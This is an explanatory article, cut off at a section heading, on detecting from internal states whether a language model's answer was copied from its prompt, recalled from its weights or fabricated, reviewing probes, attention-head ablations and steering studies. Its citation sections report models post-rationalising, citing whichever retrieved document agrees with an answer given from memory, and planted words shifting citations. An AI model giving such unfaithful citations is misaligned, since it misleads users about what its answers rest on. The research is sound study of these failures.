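# Telling context-derived answers from parametric recall and fabrication using internal signals

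## What does it mean for an answer to come from the prompt, from memory or from neither?

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it. When it answers a factual question, the content can come from the prompt, which is everything the user and the surrounding software supply, including documents fetched by a search system. It can also come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed while people use the model. Or the model can produce a definite answer that has no basis in either. The finished sentence usually reads the same in all three cases, so researchers have looked for signs of the source in the numbers the model computes while producing the answer.

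The Forth Bridge, a railway bridge west of Edinburgh, opened in 1890. If a model is asked for the year and copies it from an encyclopedia passage in the prompt, the answer is context-derived. Without the passage, a model whose training text mentioned the bridge often enough may still answer 1890, because its weights store an association between the bridge and the year. This is parametric recall. A smaller model may have no such association and still give a year, such as 1902, because a year normally follows a question of this form. That answer is a fabrication, meaning a specific answer that neither the prompt nor a stored association with the subject supports.

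An answer that comes from "neither" still depends on the weights, as does one that the model copies from a passage. A fabricated year is not a random number. The weights may well associate great railway bridges in general with the late nineteenth century, but hold no date for this particular bridge. Associations vary in strength, so the line between a weak memory and an invention is probably not sharp. "Parametric" here refers to the weights alone, whereas *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, also counts temporary internal states as parametric memory.

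### Source and truth

An answer from any of these sources can be true or false, as the bridge question illustrates.

| Source | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The passage gives 1890 and the model copies "1890" | The passage has a misprint and the model copies "1980" |
| Memory | The weights link the bridge to its opening year: "1890" | The weights link it to the opening year of the neighbouring road bridge: "1964" (false recall) |
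| Neither | With no year stored for the bridge, the model produces a plausible one, which happens to be "1890" (lucky fabrication) | With no year stored for the bridge, the model produces "1902" |

A fact-checker would mark every "1890" correct without learning where it came from. The usual categories of error also do little to identify an answer's source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a common division between intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the source text in the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which neither that text nor outside knowledge can verify. For a question without a passage, the false recall "1964" and the invention "1902" would both be extrinsic. The copied misprint does not conflict with the prompt, and the lucky fabrication goes unnoticed because it is true.

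Answers that rely on the wrong source do tend to be wrong more often, however. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) tested this in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, using questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. When a model could already recall a fact, they gave it an irrelevant passage, and when it could not, they gave it the right passage. A classifier then estimated from the model's internal states whether each answer came from the passage or from memory. Errors rose by up to about 70% when the model relied on the irrelevant passage instead of its memory, and by about 30% when it relied on memory instead of the right passage. Many errors remained even when the model had apparently used the right source.

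### What drove an answer and what merely supports it

To find out where "1890" came from, someone could search for a document containing that date. Finding one is good evidence that the answer is true, but not that the model used the document. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses separate names for supporting an answer and contributing to it. A source corroborates an answer if it contains the same words, a valid paraphrase of them, or a statement that implies the answer. This relation is between two pieces of text, so it would hold even if a different model had produced the answer.

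Contributive attribution uses a counterfactual to identify what caused a particular model to give its answer. Let M be a model and M′ the model that the same training would have produced without document s. Under one of Worledge and colleagues' definitions, s contributed to M's answer if the answer from M′ does not support M's answer. Suppose M gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If M′ gives 3,475,000 metres, s did not contribute, because removing it changed only the wording. If M′ gives "at least 3,000 kilometres", s did contribute, because some of the information was lost.

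That definition covers only training documents. In an appendix, Worledge and colleagues suggest extending it to the prompt by asking what the model would output if the prompt had not included the source. Boer and colleagues use the term more broadly. They try to identify whether an answer came mainly from the prompt or the weights, rather than scoring individual documents. This is the sense that matters for telling recall from copying, but it has only those two categories and no separate one for fabrication.

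Text in a prompt can influence an answer without supporting it, and the reverse is also possible. *ContextCite* (2024), which presents a method for scoring the influence of each part of a prompt, gives the example of a model that misinterprets a passage. Suppose the passage on the Forth Bridge says that construction started in 1882 and the bridge opened in 1890, but the model gives 1882 as the opening date. A search for supporting text would find nothing, but a contributive method should still pick out the line that the model misread.

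The opposite failure is harder to catch because the answer and its citation both look correct. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents, adds them to the prompt and often has the model cite them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite whichever document agrees. They call this post-rationalisation. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

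Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show how weak the link between an answer and its citation can be. Their baseline model, with 7 billion weights, correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. They appended four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the model again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the plot summary. Citations moved to the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported 57% for the same kind of passage, but they used a much larger model, Command R+, and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared.

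Both experiments test the citation, which is not quite the same as testing the answer. If four words can change which passage the model cites, the citation is poor evidence of what the model used. But this change does not show that "Heath Ledger" came from memory, since the model may have taken the name from the right passage and then chosen the citation by matching words.

In practice, the source of an answer matters because it determines how to fix an error. Boer and colleagues describe a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for misinformation from its chatbot. In their retelling, the chatbot told a customer that a bereavement fare could be claimed within 90 days of travel, under a rule that never existed. We can't tell what went wrong from the chatbot's answer alone. If the correct policy was in the prompt and the model ignored it, the airline needs a check that detects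 ignored evidence and triggers verification or a new retrieval. Boer and colleagues propose this use for their classifier. If the weights held an outdated policy, someone has to supply the current one in the prompt or change the weights. Changes to weights persist across sessions but, according to *Learning to Remember*, are often harder to make safely.

If the model invented the rule, there is no memory to correct, so the remedy is to find a document or have the model decline to answer. Supplying a document may not be enough, because the model may still fabricate a value that the document does not contain. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), which measures whether models respond appropriately when they lack information, tests for this separately.

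### The parts of a model and the tools for reading them

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (28 or 32 in the models that Boer and colleagues tested). At each layer it holds a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which is typically a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers must choose where to read the hidden state. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), a study of how models retrieve stored knowledge, reads it in every layer at the last token of the input, immediately before the answer begins.

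Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms the vector of each token separately. Both add to the existing vector and do not replace it. In a typical design,

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the combined update from the attention heads and m_ℓ is the update from the feed-forward layer. The running sum is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can try to measure how much each component contributed to it.

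The commonest tool for reading a hidden state is a linear probe, a small classifier of the form

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h, and b is a learned constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the probes of Boer and colleagues, p is the estimated probability that the answer came from memory rather than the prompt. Training the probe changes w and b but not the language model. Researchers keep probes simple because a simple probe can read what a state encodes without learning the task itself, a reason given in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of the states that models form during step-by-step reasoning.

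A probe's training labels determine what it detects. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to model behaviour, also fits logistic probes to hidden states layer by layer, but it labels answers as correct or incorrect. Such a probe may separate those two classes very well and still assign the same class to every "1890" in the table above.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a hidden state apart without needing labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate the state as a sum of directions,

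h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where c is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction and nearly all the strengths z are zero for any given token. Researchers call these directions latents, or features, and a latent "fires" when its strength is above zero. They then inspect the texts on which a latent fires and try to work out what it stands for, which is a matter of interpretation.

Probes and latents show that information is present in a hidden state, but not that it affects the answer. To test whether it does, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of some direction to the hidden state while the model runs and see whether the output changes. A change shows that the direction can influence behaviour, though a large artificial addition may have effects that the model's ordinary states do not.

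AUROC, a measure that recurs in the results, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful when one class is rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, only 17% of one model's states were positive on average, so a detector that always answered "no" would have been right 83% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.5.

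The other measure, macro-F1, is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of cases of the class that the detector found, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of cases it missed. With 90 context-derived answers and 10 recalled ones, a detector that labels everything context-derived is 90% accurate, but its F1 score is 0.95 for context-derived answers and 0 for recalled ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

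### No one observes the source

Probes need labelled examples for training, and every detector needs them for testing. Getting these labels is the central difficulty of the subject, because no one can observe the true source of an answer. Wallat and colleagues name the lack of ground truth as an obstacle to judging citations, and it is at least as great an obstacle here. Researchers have to base their labels on something they can observe and use that as a proxy for the source.

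Researchers can label an answer by what was in the prompt. If a model is asked for an opening date and answers "1890", they label the answer context-derived when the prompt included a passage giving that date. But the model may have recalled the year without using the passage, and when there was no passage, it could have recalled the year or guessed.

Researchers can also test what the model recalls without context. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), a study of conflicts between prompt and memory in several languages, asks the model each question without context and has it return only "true", "false" or a name. Boer and colleagues test recall with several prompts and call the result an "operational proxy" for what the weights hold. A correct reply shows that the model can recall a fact, but not that it did so on another occasion, when the prompt included a passage.

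Researchers can also intervene, for instance by deleting the passage to see whether the answer changes. Such tests need a comparison with the unedited version. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that an answer already cited for some other sentence, and 79% to 90% of those passages received a citation somewhere in the new answer. Without the planted words, the figure was 100%, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

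A deletion that doesn't change the answer is also ambiguous. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) give the example of a documentation passage about a command in pandas, a programming library. The passage supports the answer, but removing it may have no effect because the weights contain the same fact. To get more reliable labels, they trained models further on one set of cybersecurity documents and withheld another. This controls what the models have seen in training, but a model can still take an answer from a passage in its prompt that it also saw in training.

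Fabrication is the hardest of the three to label because a researcher has to show both that the prompt doesn't contain the answer and that the weights don't store the association. The researcher can confirm the first by searching the prompt, but can only infer the second from the model's failure to recall the fact, and the model might have recalled it if the question had been worded differently.

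## What happens inside a model when it copies and when it recalls?

When a model copies "1890" from a passage about the Forth Bridge, it has to move the year from the passage to the position where the answer begins. When it recalls the year, the prompt doesn't contain it, so the layers have to produce it from the name of the bridge. The computation should therefore differ even though the answer is the same. A hidden state is a running sum of what the layers have added, so part of that difference may remain there for a probe to detect. How much remains depends on how far copying and recall use different components, which researchers have tested mostly by switching components off in small open models.

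### Recall begins at the name of the subject

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced recall through prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and the next word, "Apple", is the attribute the model has to supply. The study used GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion weights, 28 layers) on about 1,200 prompts each, keeping only prompts the model completed correctly.

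In the early layers, the model gathers information about the subject at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues inspected this by multiplying hidden states by the matrix that normally turns the final state into next-token scores, which gives a ranked list of words for each state. One GPT-2 list for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Across many subjects, the share of the top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling the updates from early feed-forward layers, ten layers at a time, reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

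A language model processes each token using information only from that token and the ones before it. In "Beats Music is owned by", the information it gathers at "Music" therefore can't depend on the later words about ownership. The internal state at "Music" holds many things that the weights associate with the company, and a later step has to pick one.

Information about the relation reaches the last token next, before information about the subject does. Geva and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to chosen earlier tokens, over a window of five or nine layers, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to the tokens outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, but in higher layers.

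Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute from the subject's state. In GPT-2, the answer was the top word in at least one attention update for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the heads did more than pass along a word that was already prominent. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject to the attribute. Associations therefore seem to be stored in the attention heads as well as in the feed-forward layers.

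None of these steps requires the attribute to be true. A model that associates the Forth Bridge with 1964 would presumably recall that year in the same way, though the experiment can't confirm this because it excluded wrong answers. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that the word lists only approximate what a hidden state contains, particularly in early layers.

Other models seem to divide the work differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-based models, but finds that recall happens more in attention in Qwen-based models. *From Parameters to Answers* uses questions about which continent a country is in to separate the request, which specifies the fact to retrieve, from the retrieved fact itself. Changing the request generally affected the answer less in later layers, while changing the retrieved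 fact still mattered there. But the layers where each change had an effect partly overlapped in Gemma, and in Llama changing the request had no effect over any sustained range of layers. The three steps are a reasonable outline of recall, but researchers can't assume that a given layer does the same job in every model.

### Copying moves a word across the prompt

An attention head gives a weight to each token it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. Some heads, called retrieval heads, put much of their weight on an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to produce. In symbols, α_(t,i) is high for some i < t with x_i = x_t, where x_t is the token produced at step t and α_(t,i) is the head's weight on position i. According to *DySCO* (2026), which presents a way of generating text from long prompts, retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of all heads and help explain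 how models copy from long texts.

To copy the right word, a model also has to work out what the question asks for. If a passage on the Forth Bridge contains both 1882 and 1890, for example, the model has to recognize that the question is about the opening. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) divides the heads that process the prompt into task heads, which parse the instruction, and retrieval heads, which copy text verbatim. In an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, most of the instruction processing happened in the middle layers, and later layers retrieved the answer.

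A passage in the prompt also changes how the model uses the subject. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) covers more than 1,200 facts in LLaMA-2 and Phi-2. It uses causal tracing, among other methods, which disturbs the input and then restores individual hidden states to see which ones bring the answer back. Restoring the state at the subject's last token had less effect when a passage was present. Less information moved from the subject to the prompt's last token, and some moved there directly from the answer in the passage. A probe at the prompt's last token might detect this kind of difference.

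### Memory heads and context heads

To find out which attention heads are involved in copying from the prompt and which in recall, researchers usually create a knowledge conflict by writing a prompt that contradicts what the model has stored. If the model has stored 1890 and the passage gives 1902, the answer indicates which source the model used.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, told models that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital of France. They used only countries whose capital the model could recall, so "Paris" counted as memory and "Rome" as context. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they scored each attention head by how sensitive the model's prediction was to it. A head's memory score was

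S_m = I(memory answer) − I(context answer),

where I is the head's importance when the target is the answer in brackets. They computed a context score in the same way from cases in which the model gave the context answer. Some heads in the later layers, which they call memory heads, favoured "Paris", and others, the context heads, favoured "Rome".

In eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights, Jin and colleagues pruned the attention heads that worked against answering from memory, which raised the average share of such answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning the heads that worked against answering from context raised the share of those answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. These are strong results for a causal test, although the task was simple and the prompts followed a fixed pattern.

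Kahardipraja and colleagues ran a related test on more recent models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 7 to 9 billion weights. They traced the score of each answer back through the layers to estimate how much each head contributed to it, which they call the head's relevance R. They then computed

D = average R with a contradicting passage − average R with no passage,

taking R for the passage's answer in the first case and for the correct answer in the second. The 100 heads with the highest D became the "in-context" heads, and the 100 with the lowest became the "parametric" heads. Each group was about 10% to 15% of all heads.

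In Llama 3.1, Kahardipraja and colleagues removed each group of heads in the setting where it should matter and measured how often the reference answer still appeared. Removing 20 heads from a group lowered this rate by 14% to 64%, depending on the questions and passages. Removing all 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%, whereas removing random heads barely changed it. They chose the heads using one question set, NQ-Swap, but removing them also hurt performance on another, TriviaQA. Removing the parametric heads made little difference when the prompt contained a passage, and slightly improved the model's use of passages that contradicted its memory. Copying and recall were therefore separable in at least one direction, since the model could copy without the heads it depended on most for recall.

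Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, followed named entities through the layers and also found separate sets of attention heads for context and parametric knowledge. When the two sources disagreed, traces of the conflicting knowledge persisted across layers. Brink, Boer and Ulmer take this to mean that the signals coexist and neither directly suppresses the other, so a probe might be able to measure their relative strength even when the sources agree. The findings call for some caution because the entity probe adds a small set of trained weights to handle the words it looks for and, like any probe, can't show that the model uses what it finds.

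### Where the routes overlap

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, dispute the idea that heads belong to one source or the other, having found that highly influential heads contribute to memory and context at the same time. This may be compatible with the earlier results, because both scoring methods subtract a head's contribution to one source from its contribution to the other. A head that contributes heavily to both would score near zero and appear on neither list. The lists show that some heads lean strongly towards one source, but they can't show that most heads do.

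Copying and recall also share their early stages. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, early feed-forward layers enriched the hidden states whether the model copied or recalled its answer, and information from the question reached the last token before either candidate answer did. The two processes diverged only in the middle to late layers, where attention heads drew on the subject for recall or on the answer in the passage for copying. A probe on an early layer may therefore detect little difference between them.

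A passage can help a model recall a fact from its weights. When GPT-2 XL answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made that answer more likely, but blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made it less likely. The model apparently used the passage's mention of France to retrieve that fact. Attention to a passage therefore doesn't prove copying. To tell copying from recall, we need to know which words in the passage the model uses and what information it takes from them.

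### Pushing a model from one route to the other

Steering is another way to test whether copying and recall use distinct routes. If adding a particular direction to the hidden states turns copied answers into recalled ones, something in those states must help determine the choice. Minder, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for such a direction in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. According to *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026), they fine-tuned models on a task that required choosing between context and prior knowledge, then found a one-dimensional subspace in a single layer that worked as a continuous control over the choice.

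In a one-dimensional subspace, everything comes down to one number. If u is a direction of length 1, that number is u·h, the amount of the hidden state h that lies along u. An experimenter can set it to any value c by replacing h with

h′ = h + (c − u·h)u,

which leaves the rest of the state unchanged. That a single number can have so much influence is encouraging for linear probes, which also read a state along one direction. But the further training taught models to make exactly this choice, so the control may be cleaner than in a model without it.

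SpARE, a 2025 method by another group, uses SAE latents instead. Farahani and colleagues say it finds latents that correlate with the choice of source in several models, then changes them to favour either the retrieved text or memory. Like the one-dimensional control, SpARE acts on the general choice of source. It doesn't identify which words in the prompt an answer came from.

Farahani and colleagues wanted to steer at the level of individual words. They wrote two sentences for each of 7,642 facts. For a question about the continent of Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant sentence placed the ridge in the Americas, and the irrelevant one mentioned the Americas in connection with heirloom seeds. Both sentences contained the wrong answer, but only the relevant one offered it as an answer to the question. The steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states:

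v = μ_irrelevant − μ_relevant, and h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should push the model towards recall and a negative α towards copying. This was tested on Gemma2-2B and T5Gemma-2B, which have 2 billion weights each, and on OLMo-2, which has 1 billion. The questions were chosen so that the model could produce either the stored answer or a planted one. An authoritative false statement normally made the model copy, while a vague mention of the wrong answer normally left it to recall.

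Copying was easier to induce than recall. A push towards copying worked at the subject, the planted answer or the last token, and a multiplier of −3 was enough and kept the output fluent. A push towards recall worked only at the planted answer, needed a multiplier of +30, and sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. In Gemma2-2B, the push towards recall disrupted attention to the planted answer and shifted attention towards the subject, after which the stored answer overtook the copied one.

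"Easier" here refers to the strength and position of the steering and its side effects, not to how often it succeeded. On PopQA, one of the two question sets, steering Gemma2-2B towards recall produced the stored answer in up to 66% of cases, while steering it towards copying produced the planted answer in up to 34%. T5Gemma-2B reached about three-quarters for recall and roughly half for copying. OLMo-2 responded far less, at 25% and 15%.

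A multiplier of +30 is not necessarily a push ten times stronger than one of −3. Farahani and colleagues calculated v separately for each layer, the best layers for recall were earlier than those for copying, and vectors from different layers can have different lengths. Their instructions also told the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one and otherwise use internal knowledge, which they acknowledge may have shaped the boundary they were measuring. Because v separates relevant sentences from irrelevant ones, it may mainly represent a judgement of relevance, which normally precedes copying but isn't the same thing.

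Entropy neurons may also restrain copying at the very end of the computation. These are individual units in a feed-forward layer that affect how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, while barely changing how those tokens rank. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that gave a false statement and then repeated it without its last word, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The answer "Italy" counted as context, the model's usual completion, "France", counted as memory, and anything else, such as "Spain", counted as neither.

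The experiment switched off 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, fewer than 0.2% of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer, by fixing each at its average value. The table gives the percentage of answers that ended up in each class, with the average for 100 random sets of 12 other neurons in brackets.

| Class before | Context after | Neither after | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 99.5 (99.8) | 0.2 (0.1) | 0.3 (0.1) |
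| Neither | 2.5 (0.3) | 96.4 (99.5) | 1.1 (0.2) |
| Memory | 0.4 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.1) | 99.5 (99.7) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying and play a significant role in whether a model answers from context or memory. The direction of the effect supports the claim about copying, but the effect is small. Only 0.4% of memory answers switched to context, and most of the change came from answers that had matched neither source. The overall switching rate exceeded about 99% of the random comparisons in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only about 91% in Mistral-7B and 92% in Pythia-1.4B. The evidence that entropy neurons are special is therefore weaker in those two models.

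The "neither" class is useful because most conflict experiments have no category for such answers, but it doesn't separate fabrication from recall. Tighidet and colleagues count an answer as memory if the model gives it without the false statement, whether or not it is true. If a model has no stored association and invents the same answer both times, that answer counts as memory. Conversely, a "neither" answer may be one that the model associates with the subject but wouldn't normally rank first.

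### The limits of evidence from contradictions

Brink and colleagues object that conflict experiments mix up the source of an answer with the way a model resolves a contradiction. When a passage says "Rome" but the model recalls "Paris", a head that matters for answering "Rome" may help copy that word, or it may help override "Paris". If the passage also said "Paris", the model would have no conflict to resolve.

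Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one giving a country's correct capital and the other a false one. The model chose the capital that matched its memory 97.6% of the time. The usual rule for conflicts would count those answers as recall. But when they blocked attention to different parts of the prompt, they found that the model was copying the capital from the correct statement and no longer extracting it from the country's name. The stored fact may still have influenced which statement it copied.

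The models that Jin, Kahardipraja, Farahani, Tighidet and their colleagues used are also small. The largest had 13 billion weights, and many had fewer than 3 billion. Farahani and colleagues suggest that OLMo-2's weak response may be due to its size, although it also comes from a different model family. If size matters even between 1 and 2 billion weights, the balance between copying and recall could be quite different in much larger models.

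## Can a probe tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory?

To train a probe to detect the source of an answer, researchers need examples whose source they already know. The simplest way to get them is to create a knowledge conflict, where the prompt contradicts the model's memory and the answer indicates which one the model followed. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) trained an early set of probes this way in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*.

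### Training on contradictions

The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset in which each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as OneDrive, "is owned by" and Microsoft. Tighidet and colleagues treated a model's answer without a contradicting statement as its stored knowledge, as they did in their later study of entropy neurons. They picked the three objects of the same kind that the model was least likely to produce, and wrote a false statement with each. In one prompt, the statement that Toyota owns OneDrive came before "OneDrive is owned by". Mistral-7B answered "Microsoft", which the researchers counted as memory. Given a false statement that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has its headquarters in Lyon, Llama3-8B repeated "Lyon", which they counted as context.

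Tighidet and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether an answer was copied from the prompt or recalled, using the internal activations of four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights. At each layer, they trained separate probes on the attention output and two stages of the feed-forward layer, for each of three prompt positions: the planted answer, and the subject and relation in the final sentence. The models copied much more often than they recalled, so the researchers discarded copied answers until the two kinds were equally common. This left about 2,000 prompts per model, on which guessing would be right half the time. They also sorted the relations into eight groups, such as geography and religion, and tested each group with probes trained on the others.

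The probes were most accurate at the relation, reaching 87% in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B. Feed-forward activity predicted the label better than attention output did. The probes also did better than chance at the planted answer, before the model had processed the sentence it had to complete. But accuracy varied with which copied answers were randomly discarded, in some cases with a standard deviation of 11 points. The 87% is also the best result from many layers, positions and models.

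As a control, Tighidet and colleagues trained a probe on the first token of the prompt, before the model has processed the false statement. It scored about 50%, as expected. But this doesn't rule out that probes on later tokens detect how familiar the subject is, because the first token is often only a fragment of the subject's name, or just "The". Subjects that the models answered from memory appeared more often in The Pile, a large collection of training text, than subjects for which they copied the planted answer, so a probe on a later token could have used familiarity to predict the label.

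Brink, Boer and Ulmer object that conflict experiments mix up the source of an answer with the way a model resolves a contradiction. The objection applies especially strongly to these probes because every training example contained a contradiction. A probe could therefore learn to recognize that the model has overridden a false statement, and might have little to detect when a retrieved passage agrees with the model's memory or contains new information. The early success at the planted answer doesn't rule this out, because the model's state there may reflect how implausible "Toyota" was as the owner of OneDrive. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover prompts that agree with the stored fact or are unrelated to it.

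### Training without contradictions

Brink and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by making sure only one source could supply each answer. Their dataset, AttriWiki, starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picks up to three names from each passage, leaving out quantities, precise dates and names that closely resemble the page's title.

The model under study then gets three prompts for each name. For a passage about the Battle of Evesham, fought in England in 1265, the name might be King Henry III. The first prompt is a short dialogue in which Alice can't remember who was king at the time and Bob starts to tell her. The second asks directly who was king. The third is the passage itself, cut off just before the king's name first appears. The name counts as known if the model produces it or a close synonym in response to any of the three, and as unknown otherwise.

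The rule is deliberately lenient because if the model could partly recall a name that the tests had marked as unknown, some of the supposedly context-derived examples could draw on both sources. The drawback is that a name may count as known when the model only made a good guess, since a passage that stops just short of the answer contains plenty of clues. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", perhaps only because the name sounds Swedish.

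GPT-4o-mini creates a memory example by rewriting the passage to remove every mention of a known name. It creates a context example by leaving an unknown name in place and removing a different one, so that both kinds of passage show signs of editing. It then adds an unfinished sentence, such as "The king during the battle is called", for the tested model to complete. Brink and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and got between 24,000 and 27,000 examples per model. Roughly half of the names were known.

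They read the hidden states at two positions, the first token that the model generated and the last token of the name. The simplest of their probes used only the final layer. Their main probe learned how much to draw on each layer:

h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L, with α_ℓ = exp(θ_ℓ) / (exp(θ₁) + … + exp(θ_L)),

p = σ(w·h̄ + b).

Here L is the number of layers, h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and θ_ℓ is a learned number that sets the layer's weight. The formula for α_ℓ makes the weights positive and ensures they add up to 1. The same weights apply to every example. An ordinary linear probe then takes the blended state h̄ and outputs p, again the estimated probability of recall. No Wikipedia article contributed examples to both training and testing.

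The table gives the macro-F1 of the linear probes on the held-out examples. The last column is for two classifiers that were given only the text of the passages.

| Model | Final layer, first generated token | Weighted layers, first generated token | Weighted layers, last token of name | Passage text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.652 and 0.663 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.660 and 0.667 |
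| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.675 and 0.648 |

Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network added only about one point. At the first generated token, the probe gave the most weight to layer 16 in Llama, 19 in Mistral and 21 in Qwen. This fits the earlier finding that copying and recall share their early stages and diverge in the middle to late layers.

Guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.5, so the wording of the passages gives some information about the label. Passages for context examples contained more phrases such as "born in" and "towns", while those for memory examples contained more names of countries and nationalities, probably because models know more about countries than about small towns. The effect is mild compared with the one in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), which studies layer-by-layer signs of reliance on memory. On one set of texts with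 labels based on dates, its detector scored between 0.71 and 0.95 in eight models, but a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.965. AttriWiki's probes score far higher than a classifier could from the wording of the passages alone.

### New questions and old conflicts

Without further training, the weighted-layer probe also worked on two other sets of questions. SQuAD questions came with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, and the probe classified 92% to over 99% of the answers as context-derived. WebQuestions came with no passage, and the probe classified 95% to over 99% of the answers as recalled. But the correct label was always "context-derived" for SQuAD and always "recalled" for WebQuestions, so a detector that only checked whether the prompt contained a passage would have scored 100% on both.

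The conflict prompts are a harder test because they contain both labels. On prompts made with Tighidet and colleagues' method, the AttriWiki probe had a macro-F1 of 0.771 for Llama, 0.806 for Mistral and 0.793 for Qwen. A probe trained on such conflicts scored 0.640, 0.745 and 0.757, respectively. Brink and colleagues conclude that training without conflicts is both sufficient and preferable.

The comparison doesn't establish that, because the two probes differ in other ways. The conflict-trained probe used the best single layer and read the prompt's last token, before the answer began. The AttriWiki probe combined all the layers and read the answer's first token, where the source is probably easier to detect.

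The amount of training data may matter too. The AttriWiki probes trained on about 16,000 to 17,000 examples per model. Going by the group sizes Brink and colleagues list, there were only 668 conflict prompts for Llama, 1,036 for Mistral and 4,156 for Qwen. The AttriWiki probe's lead was 13 points in Llama, 6 in Mistral and just under 4 in Qwen, so it was smallest where the other probe had the most data. If each probe was again tested on one group and trained on the others, the one tested on Mistral's 920 geographic prompts had only 116 training prompts. Three models are too few to say how much of the lead the amount of training data explains.

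The AttriWiki probe's results also varied by subject. It scored between 0.76 and 0.84 on geographic facts, which made up most of the conflict prompts. On facts about companies and their products, which AttriWiki's training data hardly covers, it scored 0.37 in Mistral, 0.54 in Llama and 0.63 in Qwen, where the conflict-trained probe scored 0.76. If the probe detected only the source of an answer, a change of topic shouldn't matter this much, but the company groups for Llama and Mistral contained only 52 and 100 prompts.

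### What else the probe could be detecting

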